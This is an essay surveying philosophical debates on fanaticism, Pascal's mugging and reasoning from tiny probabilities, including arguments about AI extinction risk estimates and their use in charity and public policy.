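Most people would prefer a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives to saving one life for certain. They would presumably also accept another slight drop in probability for another vast increase in the number saved, and so on. Each trade multiplies the chance of success by 0.999999, so after about 13.8 million trades it has fallen to one in a million, and more trades can make it as small as you like. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last option is better than the certain rescue, however small its chance of success, and fanaticism is true.

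To avoid fanaticism, a person must say that at some point in the chain no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a one-in-a-million loss of probability. Wilkinson concedes that many people will find this easier to believe than fanaticism.

#### The problem of scale

He then asks how such a person would treat smaller benefits. Suppose a donor thinks that no one-in-a-million gamble, however large the prize, is better than saving one life for certain. She might still prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^20 lives to the certainty of giving somebody one more day of life. But if both benefits are multiplied by 25,000, roughly the number of days in a lifetime, the sure benefit becomes a whole life, and she must prefer it to the gamble. Her preference has reversed even though the ratio between the two benefits is the same.

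She could avoid this by refusing the gamble even when the alternative is one extra day or one extra minute. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than any benefit at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of trades would take her from certainty down to one in a million. At those two probabilities, she could not prefer a chance of saving 10^30 lives to a chance of adding one minute to somebody's life, if the chance of the extra minute were higher by one part in a trillion. Wilkinson thinks both results are absurd.

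#### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks the worst trouble comes from events that the choice cannot affect. If what matters is the total value of the world's whole history, then a donor who does not know how well life went in ancient Egypt is uncertain about part of that total. Her gift won't change that part, so this uncertainty should not affect which charity she chooses.

He shows that it can. His proof uses stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected value accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

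Suppose the donor's uncertainty about Egypt follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very long tails, with a scale of a million lives. She can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an immense number. Saving the one life raises the chance that total value reaches the middle of the curve by about one in three million. The gamble raises that chance by one in two million, because half the time Egypt alone would have fallen short. If the prize is large enough, the gamble does at least as well at every other level of total value. By stochastic dominance, she must then prefer the gamble, even if she would have rejected it had she known exactly what happened in Egypt.

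Wilkinson then supposes that the donor is instead uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. The donor could spend years researching how well life went there. She already knows that, whatever she learned, she would conclude that the gamble is no better than saving the life. Yet until she does the research, she must say that the gamble is better. Accepting fanaticism removes the conflict because, with a large enough prize, the gamble is better whether or not she does the research.

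The proof depends on those long tails, and Wilkinson allows that someone may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule them out. But the proof would work just as well with events in distant galaxies, which people know far less about. A donor who rejects fanaticism could still question Wilkinson's assumption that donors should add up the value of all of history when choosing a charity.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

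People who reject fanaticism often propose ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Wilkinson traces the idea to Jean le Rond d'Alembert and Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon in the eighteenth century. More recently, the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have favoured versions of it.

Monton's reason, which resembles Baez's worry about averages, is that people live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a gamble with a tiny chance of success. Wilkinson answers that the moral state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so a policy of taking such gambles would eventually benefit the world even if most gamblers won nothing. This answer works well enough for one-in-a-million chances, but if all eight billion people alive each took one independent gamble at odds of one in 10^20, the chance that any of them would win is less than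 one in ten billion.

Smith starts from the fact that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Since a rule for human beings has to tolerate small errors, Smith says, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small number ε. (He prefers to let ε vary with the choice, which is compatible with fanaticism. Buffon wanted a fixed one.)

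Wilkinson's main objection is that this reasoning has no natural place to stop. If a rule about zero must tolerate an error of ε, then the new rule about ε must tolerate the same error, and people may ignore any probability below 2ε. Repeating the step raises the threshold to 3ε, 4ε and eventually 1, so people may ignore everything. To prevent this, Smith has to require precision at some threshold, and zero is less arbitrary than any other number.

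That objection defeats one justification for a threshold, but someone could still adopt a threshold of, say, 10^-16 and admit that it is arbitrary. Tarsney also reports Cibinel's argument that ignoring small probabilities avoids fanaticism only if one accepts circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Tarsney argues that *anti-fanaticism*, the view that rationality requires people to reject some long shots however large the prize, conflicts in its general form with three principles that are very hard to deny. One is that preferences shouldn't be circular. He distinguishes anti-fanaticism from the more modest view that rationality doesn't require people to accept every long shot, and he does not conclude that everyone should be a fanatic. Deriving even a weak version of fanaticism from his result takes more contentious premises, including that a rational person can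 rank every pair of options. Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism drop that premise and leave some gambles unranked.

### The honesty argument

An advocate might also argue from small probabilities because any other argument would misrepresent their reasons. Suppose an engineer's project needs £5 million, and she believes it has a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. By her estimate, it would save 160,000 lives in expectation, at about £31 each, without counting future generations. She is working on it only because of that small chance of preventing so many deaths.

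Suppose an advocate supports a project because it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of an enormous impact. When a donor asks why he should contribute, the honest answer is that small-probability argument. If she is determined to argue only from medium probabilities, she will be tempted to tell him that the chance is 5%. That would exaggerate the expected benefit 2,500 times, and he might divert money from something that would have done more good. She could instead talk about the project's useful by-products and hope he never asks about the odds. Everything she said would be true, but he would be giving for reasons she does not find convincing.

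Yudkowsky did not recommend either course, and a rule about which arguments to use does not permit lying. The engineer could follow the rule by looking for a better project, or by not asking for money. But if this is the best project she can find and she is right about the odds, staying silent would mean 160,000 more deaths in expectation. She would also be withholding a fact the donor might have wanted to know.

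The best reply from those who would argue only from medium probabilities is that an advocate may be able to tell the whole truth without a small-probability argument. Tarsney points out that in most real choices the small probability is the difference between two larger ones. A voter's favourite candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not she votes, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. Likewise, there is some substantial chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, and a well-chosen project might lower it a little.

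So if the engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, she can say that her project would reduce it to 9.998%. The donor can examine her evidence for the 10% and then ask what the £5 million would change. She has hidden nothing from him, and she has never told him that the size of the danger doesn't matter.

Tarsney himself draws a less comfortable lesson from the distinction. In one choice, the options are a sure gain of 1 and a 0.2% chance of gaining 1,000. In another, the prize of 1,000 already has about a 50% chance, and the options are adding 1 to whatever happens and raising that chance by 0.2 percentage points. The gamble has the same advantage in expected value in both choices, and Tarsney thinks anyone who finds it fanatical in the first will feel the same about the second. The engineer's donor may therefore agree that the danger is real and still think it unreasonable to pay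 £5 million for a change of 0.002 percentage points.

The reply also can't be used when the catastrophe itself is very unlikely. If the engineer thought the catastrophe had a one in 40,000 chance of happening, and that her project would almost certainly prevent it, she would have no medium probability to report. She would have to give the small one or not raise the subject.

### What a proof of fanaticism would settle

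If Wilkinson's whole argument holds, someone who agrees with an advocate about the odds and the stakes can't turn her down merely because the odds are tiny, and calling her reasoning fanatical doesn't refute it.

Someone convinced of fanaticism could still say that the stakes of a particular cause were too small. Fanaticism implies that for every probability *some* prize is large enough, but the prize a real cause offers may not be that large. On the expected-value rule, even Bostrom's 10^52 lives are worth less than one certain life if the chance of securing them is 10^-60. A convinced fanatic should also switch causes if another advocate described a slightly less likely catastrophe that threatened a trillion times as many lives.

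The proof would also take the probabilities as given and show only how to rank gambles, so it would give a listener who doubts the advocate's figures no reason to believe them. Yudkowsky's warnings about how the argument sounds would still apply.

A *disproof* of fanaticism would leave just as much unsettled. It would show that some probabilities are too small to matter however large the payoff, but the cut-off might be as low as 10^-30, in which case the engineer with one chance in 50,000 could carry on as before. If Tarsney's intermediate view is correct, the engineer and a donor who turns her down could agree on every figure and both be rational.

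## The demand that the probability be supported first

Some sceptics hold that nobody should ask others to act on a probability of any size before giving evidence for it. They object to a claimed 10% chance of catastrophe, and to a claimed chance of one in a billion, if the advocate has not shown where the number comes from.

Holden Karnofsky made an early case for this view in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was replying to people who estimate a donation's value by multiplying several rough guesses. Some had told GiveWell that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, since "any imaginable probability of success" would give those charities the highest expected value. People who rely on such estimates often defend them as unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky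 thought an unbiased estimate could still mislead a donor badly if it was unreliable.

### Adjusting an estimate for its reliability

Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. With that formula, three 5-star reviews produce a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

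The ten imaginary reviews are a prior, a view of what is likely before one looks at the evidence about a particular case. Combining a prior with new evidence in this way is a Bayesian adjustment. Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky measured reliability by the likely size of the error. He assumed that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose spread is measured in standard deviations (about two-thirds of the curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle). If the prior has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the estimate is *e* with an error of *t*, then:

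adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, with less weight on whichever is less certain. Karnofsky's examples use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is ordinary for an action to differ from the average by 1. An estimate of 10 is an extraordinary claim, and its adjusted value depends heavily on the estimate's error.

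| Error in an estimate of 10 | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In a Pascal's mugging, the estimate is so rough that its error is about as large as the estimate. When both equal *X*, the formula simplifies to *X*/(*X*² + 1). An action claimed to be worth 10^6 then has an adjusted value of 10^6 / (10^12 + 1), or about 10^-6. An action claimed to be worth 100 has an adjusted value of about 0.01, which is ten thousand times as large. Larger claims therefore count for less. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, since a stranger who threatens to harm one person unless you give him $10 is more believable than one who threatens to harm an unimaginable number.

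Many people try to be cautious by assuming that an estimate is probably worthless. They reason that if there is a 99.99% chance that the claim of 10^6 is completely wrong, the action is still worth 0.0001 × 10^6 = 100. That is a hundred million times the adjusted value. Karnofsky similarly criticized people who multiply a suspiciously high estimate by 1%, 10% or 20%. These discounts sound severe, but they aren't based on how reliable the estimate is.

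Under the same formula, an advocate could raise a claim's adjusted value with better evidence. If she reduced the error on her claim of 10^6 from a million to 1, its adjusted value would rise from a millionth to 500,000. Several unrelated lines of evidence are especially useful because their errors are unlikely to coincide.

Karnofsky did not expect donors to use the formula, and he admitted that he could not state the right prior for charities. He relied on rules of thumb, such as requiring more evidence when someone asks more of him. He also worried that if donors simply gave to the charity with the highest estimate, charities would have an incentive to announce a promising programme and then disclose nothing that might show it was failing.

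### The dependence on thin tails

Critics objected that a bell curve gives almost no probability to exceptional values. Toby Ord raised this in the comments on GiveWell's post, after Karnofsky had criticised the method used in Ord's 2010 paper on the chance that a risk calculation is wrong. Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates using a prior, but he thought neither a bell curve nor a log-normal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) was the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging.

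*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, develops the objection. It quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones. Under a normally distributed prior, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean is less than one in hundreds of billions. Shulman thought such a prior would have ruled out some of the best existing charities.

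He also drew a deliberately absurd conclusion from it. If humanity has a good chance of a long and populous future, some charities, such as those that tracked dangerous asteroids, must have been immensely valuable. The prior implies that no charity is immensely valuable, so humanity will not have such a future.

The reply also describes a magic coin that always lands heads if people can secure an astronomically valuable future and is fair if they can't. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. But under Karnofsky's example prior, a value of a million is less likely than a value of zero by a factor of e^(5 × 10^11). Each head doubles the odds, so a person would need about 720 billion heads in a row to consider the two values equally likely. At one toss per second, that would take about 23,000 years.

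Part of Karnofsky's conclusion holds without assuming a bell curve. Suppose an invention has a 49.99% chance of being worthless, a 50% chance of a return of 1 and a 0.01% chance of a return of 100. The expected return is 0.51. An analyst then reports that the return is 100. Half the time she reports the true return, and otherwise she picks one of the three answers at random. She is therefore four times as likely to report 100 if it is true as if it is false, but her report raises the expected return only to about 0.54, because a return of 100 was so unlikely to begin with.

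If the highest return is a million instead of 100 and its probability stays at 0.01%, the expected return is about 100 before the analyst reports and about 400 afterwards. Karnofsky accepted that the dispute depends on whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. He thought it did in any reasonable prior, and that other priors had strange implications.

Even if he is right about that, the probability may not fall fast enough to defeat the advocate's argument. The LessWrong reply gives an example in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The more effective charities are harder to find, but evidence can overcome long odds. A traveller who thinks she has spotted a friend in a foreign city might start with odds of billions to one against it being her friend, and be certain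 that it is after a short conversation.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answered that he had used the bell curve only as an illustration. Suppose someone tells a donor that her gift will save 10^50 lives, and she has no idea whether the gift's true expected value is close to zero, close to 10^49 or somewhere in between. An estimate that vague barely favours one figure over another, so it should leave her general view of charities almost unchanged, even if that view allows for some extreme successes.

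Karnofsky later added a note explaining that he had used medians because fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. This is a weakness in his answer, since expected value is a mean, and a few extreme possibilities can account for nearly all of a mean while hardly moving the median. He said his general points applied to means too, but he had not built a realistic distribution to show this. Someone who already gives extreme payoffs substantial weight could accept his account of vague estimates and still side with the advocate.

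### Ranking actions without ruling out events

Some critics thought Karnofsky's prior committed him to giving enormous events almost no chance of happening. He replied that the prior was about how good one action is compared with others. Suppose action A has a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. A person who concludes that A is vastly better may have overestimated A's chance of success. She may also have underestimated B's value, because the person B saves may help others and so have some tiny chance of affecting the distant future too. If the future could be enormous, both actions become more valuable.

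Karnofsky compared this with a hundred investments by a naive investor. Several may make enormous gains, but one should still expect each investment to lose money on average.

He also denied that assigning a tiny probability is a sign of a closed mind. If a computer picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100, everyone should give each number a chance of 10^-100. After one glance at the screen, they will rightly be almost certain of the result.

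Karnofsky thought he and the LessWrong critic agreed that a charity deserves donations if and only if it can make "a strong overall case" that it will have an impact. It is not enough to argue that even a tiny probability of success would have a high expected value. He accepted that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat the case for existential risk charities in general, and claimed only that it defeats the case for those with no better argument than this one.

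Karnofsky was particularly suspicious of reasoning that begins with ignorance. Suppose a person hears that a donation will save 10^50 lives and doesn't feel confident enough to put the claim's probability below one in a million. She uses that figure and concludes that the donation saves 10^44 lives in expectation. She is now nearly certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable, even though she started by admitting that she didn't know. Karnofsky thought bets encourage this mistake. He would hesitate to bet at a million to one that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind him, because he could lose so much, but his reluctance doesn't mean that the monster has a one-in-a-million chance of being there.

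None of this rules out arguing from small probabilities. Karnofsky said he would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claimed to offer it. He thought a donor who knew the people and issues well enough could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. Yudkowsky wanted campaigners to argue from medium probabilities, but by Karnofsky's standard, a well-supported one-in-a-million chance is a better basis for an appeal than an unsupported 10% chance.

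### The nontrivial probability gambit

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) makes a similar demand of longtermists. A critic says that some claim about the future is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. The longtermist disputes neither point. In what Thorstad calls a gambit, she replies that the claim still deserves a "nontrivial" probability, say 1%, and that this is enough because the stakes are so high.

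His main example is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, had argued that high existential risk tends to *reduce* the value of preventing it. For instance, if the risk were 20% in every century, a humanity that survived this century would survive only four more on average. People who think the danger is great and the future astronomically valuable therefore need a reason to expect the danger to pass.

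Thorstad objects, as in the many-gods objection to Pascal, that anyone can name more claims with high stakes and low probabilities. He calls this the naming game. In his "time of carols", somebody ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to endless Christmas carols. In his "time of Carol", a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. The right answer is to say that both stories are implausible, not to invent a kind ruler named Darryl to balance Carol. Thorstad thinks people must judge the time of perils the same way, by arguing about how plausible it is.

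He also argues that very low probabilities are ubiquitous. Countless incompatible stories about the future are possible, and at most 100 of them could have a probability of 1% each. Most must have far less, and Thorstad would readily put the time of carols below 10^-100. The versions of the time of perils that support the highest stakes combine several claims:

- Existential risk is startlingly high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
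- It will fall dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

If each claim had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 0.8%. At 10% each, it would be one in 10,000. Thorstad gives no figure, but he says it is not obvious that the right one is near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

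The comparison with carols is unfair in some ways. One commenter pointed out that there are many more ways for risk to fall than for everyone to end up tied up and listening to carols. People also want to avoid dying in disasters and will probably keep working to prevent them, whereas few will ever want a time of carols. These are good reasons to give the time of perils a probability much higher than 10^-100, but they do not show that it should be as high as 1%.

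### The cost of repeated use

An advocate may be able to use the gambit once without undermining her case. Thorstad also objects that the advocate will need it again whenever a critic doubts another of her assumptions, and that each use makes her cause less valuable.

One of the writers he criticizes, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gave Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives a 0.01% chance of being right. Lowering existential risk by 10^-20 would then save 10^52 × 10^-4 × 10^-20 = 10^28 lives in expectation. If the blogger answers each new objection by saying that the disputed assumption has at least a 1% chance of being true, each answer multiplies the expected value by 0.01.

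| Further uses of the gambit | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^28 |
| 1 | 10^26 |
| 7 | 10^14 |
| 12 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 1 |

Fourteen uses reduce 10^28 lives to one. Thorstad notes that longtermists also answer moral objections this way. Three days after using the gambit about the size of the future, the same blogger argued that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic.

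The gambit stops working sooner for people who ignore probabilities below a threshold. Monton's threshold is 5 × 10^-16. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that carefully spending $1 billion would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. That is far above Monton's threshold, but six uses of the gambit at 1% each would reduce it to 10^-17, which is below it.

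These calculations hold only if each objection raises a separate doubt. If three of them depend on whether humanity will ever leave the Earth, a defender should discount her estimate only once for all three. If she has good evidence for an assumption, she might also give it a 50% chance, which lowers her estimate much less than a 1% chance would.

Bentham's Bulldog also answers the arithmetic by allowing a one-in-a-trillion chance that the future contains something like 2^(10^15) happy minds, and some chance that it contains infinitely many. Fourteen discounts make little difference to the first number and none to the second. But an argument that works however low the probability falls is a version of Pascal's wager, and critics can just as easily propose infinite payoffs that favor the opposite choice.

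### Chappell's reply

Thorstad also criticized Richard Yetter Chappell, who had argued that a 1% credence in a high-stakes picture of the future is enough to make the expected stakes high. Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his original argument already made an exception for opposite possibilities that cancel the high stakes, and that he found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

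He added that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. His numbers were enough for readers whose own estimates were close to them, and he had not tried to persuade anyone who thought the probability was negligible.

Chappell had been answering a paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" and the hypothesis "probably false". Thorstad concluded from this that pessimism about existential risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell calls this the "best model fallacy", which is deciding which model is most likely to be true and then calculating expected value from that model alone. As Chappell remembered it, the paper never argued that the probability was *negligible*, so he resented being accused of not answering that argument.

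In a later comment, Chappell rejected Thorstad's view of who has to supply the evidence. Reasonable people start with different views about which claims are implausible, and Chappell found some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme. He thought, for example, that nobody could be confident that interstellar colonisation won't happen in the next 2,000 years. He said that treating one's own starting point as the default, and demanding extensive argument from everyone else, was "stacking the deck". In his view, a person who wants to change someone's mind has to offer them an argument.

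Thorstad and Chappell agree more than their tone suggests. Thorstad accepts that nontrivial probabilities can support high expected stakes, and Chappell accepts that a negligible probability would not. The sentences Chappell quotes from the earlier paper look like the mistake he describes, because a claim that is "probably false" could still have a probability of 1% or 20%. Thorstad's later argument that the probability may be far below 1% would correct this, if it succeeds. Chappell didn't try to settle that question, but referred readers to Shulman's case that civilisation could become very stable if it survives the next few centuries.

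Chappell's own rule, that whoever wants to change a mind has to give reasons, usually puts the burden on the campaigner, because she is the one asking for money or support. Chappell's explanation of expected value may be enough for a listener who already gives the time of perils a 1% chance. But a listener who gives it 10^-15 needs evidence for a higher probability, and telling him that "just 1%" would be enough doesn't provide any. The same rule applies to Thorstad when he tries to persuade a longtermist to give up her cause.

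### Anchoring on round probabilities

One per cent is easy to think of and sounds modest, which may be why people choose it when they have little evidence. Another participant in the discussion thought that people comparing several models usually give each one at least a tenth of an equal share of the probability, even if they have no idea which is right.

The commenter illustrated the danger with gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, an exponent of −2. Suppose someone who knows no physics considers exponents of −2, −20 and −200. She assigns a probability of 93.3% to the correct answer and only 3.3% to each of the others. Her average is about −9.2, which is badly wrong, even though she favoured the right answer and seemed suitably humble. Plenty of evidence excludes the other two exponents, but she doesn't know about it. He thought people make the same mistake about the future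 when they notice that the stakes are astronomical but don't consider that the right probability may be astronomically low.

If a campaigner has no more evidence for a probability of 1% than for one in ten million, choosing 1% multiplies the expected value she claims by 100,000. But a sceptic who rounds every unfamiliar danger down to zero is also choosing a convenient number without better evidence.

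### Extinction probabilities in public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should demand evidence for a probability before acting on it. They compare forecasts of extinction from AI with an unsupported claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Nobody would act on that claim without asking for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to ask when the subject is AI.

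Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents, but extinction from AI has none. The second is to use a theory, as scientists sometimes do, for example to estimate how often large asteroids strike from the many small impacts they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

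| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot justify trusting one forecaster over another about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet because their forecasts otherwise match, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. And once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters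 may start from those figures and make only small changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them useful. They object to governments using them to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes the public a justification that reasonable people can examine. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A campaigner asking a private donor for £1,000 would not have to meet the same standard as one asking a legislature to halt AI development.

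The lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology instead of the future systems that people fear. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the pair can be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* it.

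Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities. She worked for the forecasting website Metaculus. In her view, everyone who discusses policy makes predictions, and words such as "negligible" only hide how much they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gave such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate sharply. Her colleague had thought it 80% likely and hardly changes his. Their numbers show which events would bring them closer together. (Hickman has the sceptic move to one in 1,000, but to be consistent she could not go above one in 10,000, since 1% of that is already her original one in a million.)

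Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence that forecasts can help with events that seem unique, but weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasters of the invasion had earlier wars and visible troop movements to learn from. Hickman suggests trusting people who have repeatedly been right about the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful, but doubt that skill at making them carries over to predicting extinction.

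### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The evidence guarantees a star on one face in six, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will say that the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much is unknown.

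A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One expert might put the chance of extinction from AI at 25% because a quarter of the evidence points towards it and three-quarters points away. Another might have almost no evidence, and assign 0.1% of her confidence to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. Her evidence also favours safety by three to one, so she may give the same 25%. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

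A campaigner who answered both questions could no longer present a guess as a finding. Her listener would still have to decide what to do about the 99.6%. One donor might fund research because so much is unknown, while another might refuse to give until there was more evidence.

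## Small probabilities as ordinary risks, and which probability counts

People often spend money and effort on risks far below 1%, and nobody accuses them of falling for a trick. Lewis was writing for people who work on existential risks and worry that they have fallen for Pascal's wager. Some had told him that they must have, because they put the risk they worked on at only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Lewis thought this was a mistake. If a risk is a hundred times smaller, work on it is worth a hundred times less, other things being equal. That is a reason to compare the work with other work, but it doesn't justify dismissing it out of hand.

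### One in a million

Lewis proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least one in a million, a threshold he considers very conservative. He concedes that one in ten billion seems "reasonably pascalian" and that a chance of 10^-60 may call for different rules.

Lewis's main example is engine failure. Pilots prepare for it before every take-off and rehearse it in simulators, and manufacturers design airliners to fly and land on one engine if the other stops. Fatal crashes from engine failure are so rare that the latest he could find were in the 1990s.

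Each precaution removes only part of the risk. Suppose an engine fails on one flight in 100,000, and the pilots' briefing prevents a crash in one of every 1,000 failures. The briefing then saves one flight in 100 million. A pilot who skipped it would almost certainly cause no harm, but people admire pilots who give it every time. Lewis makes the same point about building inspectors. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and one sloppy inspection rarely causes a collapse, but nobody ridicules an inspector for being thorough.

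Airlines make millions of flights a year, so engineers can count failures and learn from them, whereas extinction can happen only once. One reader replied to Lewis that the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. The chance that one vote decides an election, for example, may be minute, but it comes from a well-understood model. That chance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the number of people affected grows, so voting seems about as worthwhile in an enormous country as in a small one. Lewis agreed that weak evidence is a reason for caution, but wanted people to express that caution in numbers. Someone who finds AI catastrophe outlandish could lower her estimate by several factors of ten, and should then treat the remaining risk like any other.

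Lewis also suggests a different tone for talking about these causes. Safety engineers try to make heroics unnecessary, since a last-minute rescue means the system depended on one person. He hopes that existential risks are as remote as plane crashes and that each person's work makes them only slightly less likely, though he believes the risks he works on are much more likely than that. An advocate who adopted this tone could ask for support as a fire inspectorate does, without suggesting that any donor will save the world.

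### Seat belts and voting

In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo (2018) uses the comparison to challenge rules for dismissing long shots. Kokotajlo thinks projects to improve the far future "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", meaning that it is hard to find a rule that excludes them without also excluding wearing seat belts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors.

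*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the risk of death from driving 500 miles, or cycling 35, as about one in a million. If a seat belt prevents a third of driving deaths, wearing one lowers the risk by one in three million over 500 miles and by roughly one in a billion over a single mile. A person who ignored every chance below one in a million, and judged each journey separately, would never wear a seat belt.

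The comparison is open to two objections. First, people may not be acting on the tiny probability. Greaves and MacAskill admit that people may wear a belt on a short drive for other reasons, such as habit or the law, and many voters go to the polls out of duty. If so, their behaviour doesn't show that they accept reasoning from tiny probabilities. Second, Kokotajlo's challenge works only against rules about the *size* of a probability. Karnofsky judged estimates by their reliability, so he can easily separate seat belts from speculative causes, because crash statistics support the estimate for seat belts.

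Kokotajlo concluded that it is naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion, and just as naive to call longtermists victims of Pascal's mugging. In a later introduction to the series, he wrote that he still stood by it, and he particularly valued its picture of "funnel-shaped action profiles". The less likely an action's possible outcomes are, the larger the gains and losses they range over, so a plot of them widens like a funnel. This is true of fastening a seat belt as well as of funding AI research, so a solution to the puzzle has to work for both.

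### Counting only people alive today

If these are ordinary risks, an advocate can defend her cause without mentioning future generations. She can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a project's benefits with its cost.

Greaves and MacAskill multiply two cautious lower bounds to get one chance in 100,000 that $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe. They put the chance of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more, and think the money would avert it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

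With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $12,500 each. Whether $12,500 per life is a good price depends on who is paying.

| Comparison | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Malaria nets, on Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark | $4,000 |
| The AI spending, counting only people now alive | $12,500 |
| Lowest value of a life used by the US Department of Transportation | about $7 million |
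| The department's main figure | $11.8 million |

The department's figures come from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should therefore buy nets. But a government that already pays millions of dollars per life saved by safer roads has a strong reason to fund the AI work, even if it refuses to gamble on tiny chances of astronomical benefits. If it counted only the 330 million people in the United States, the expected benefit would be 3,300 lives, at about $300,000 each.

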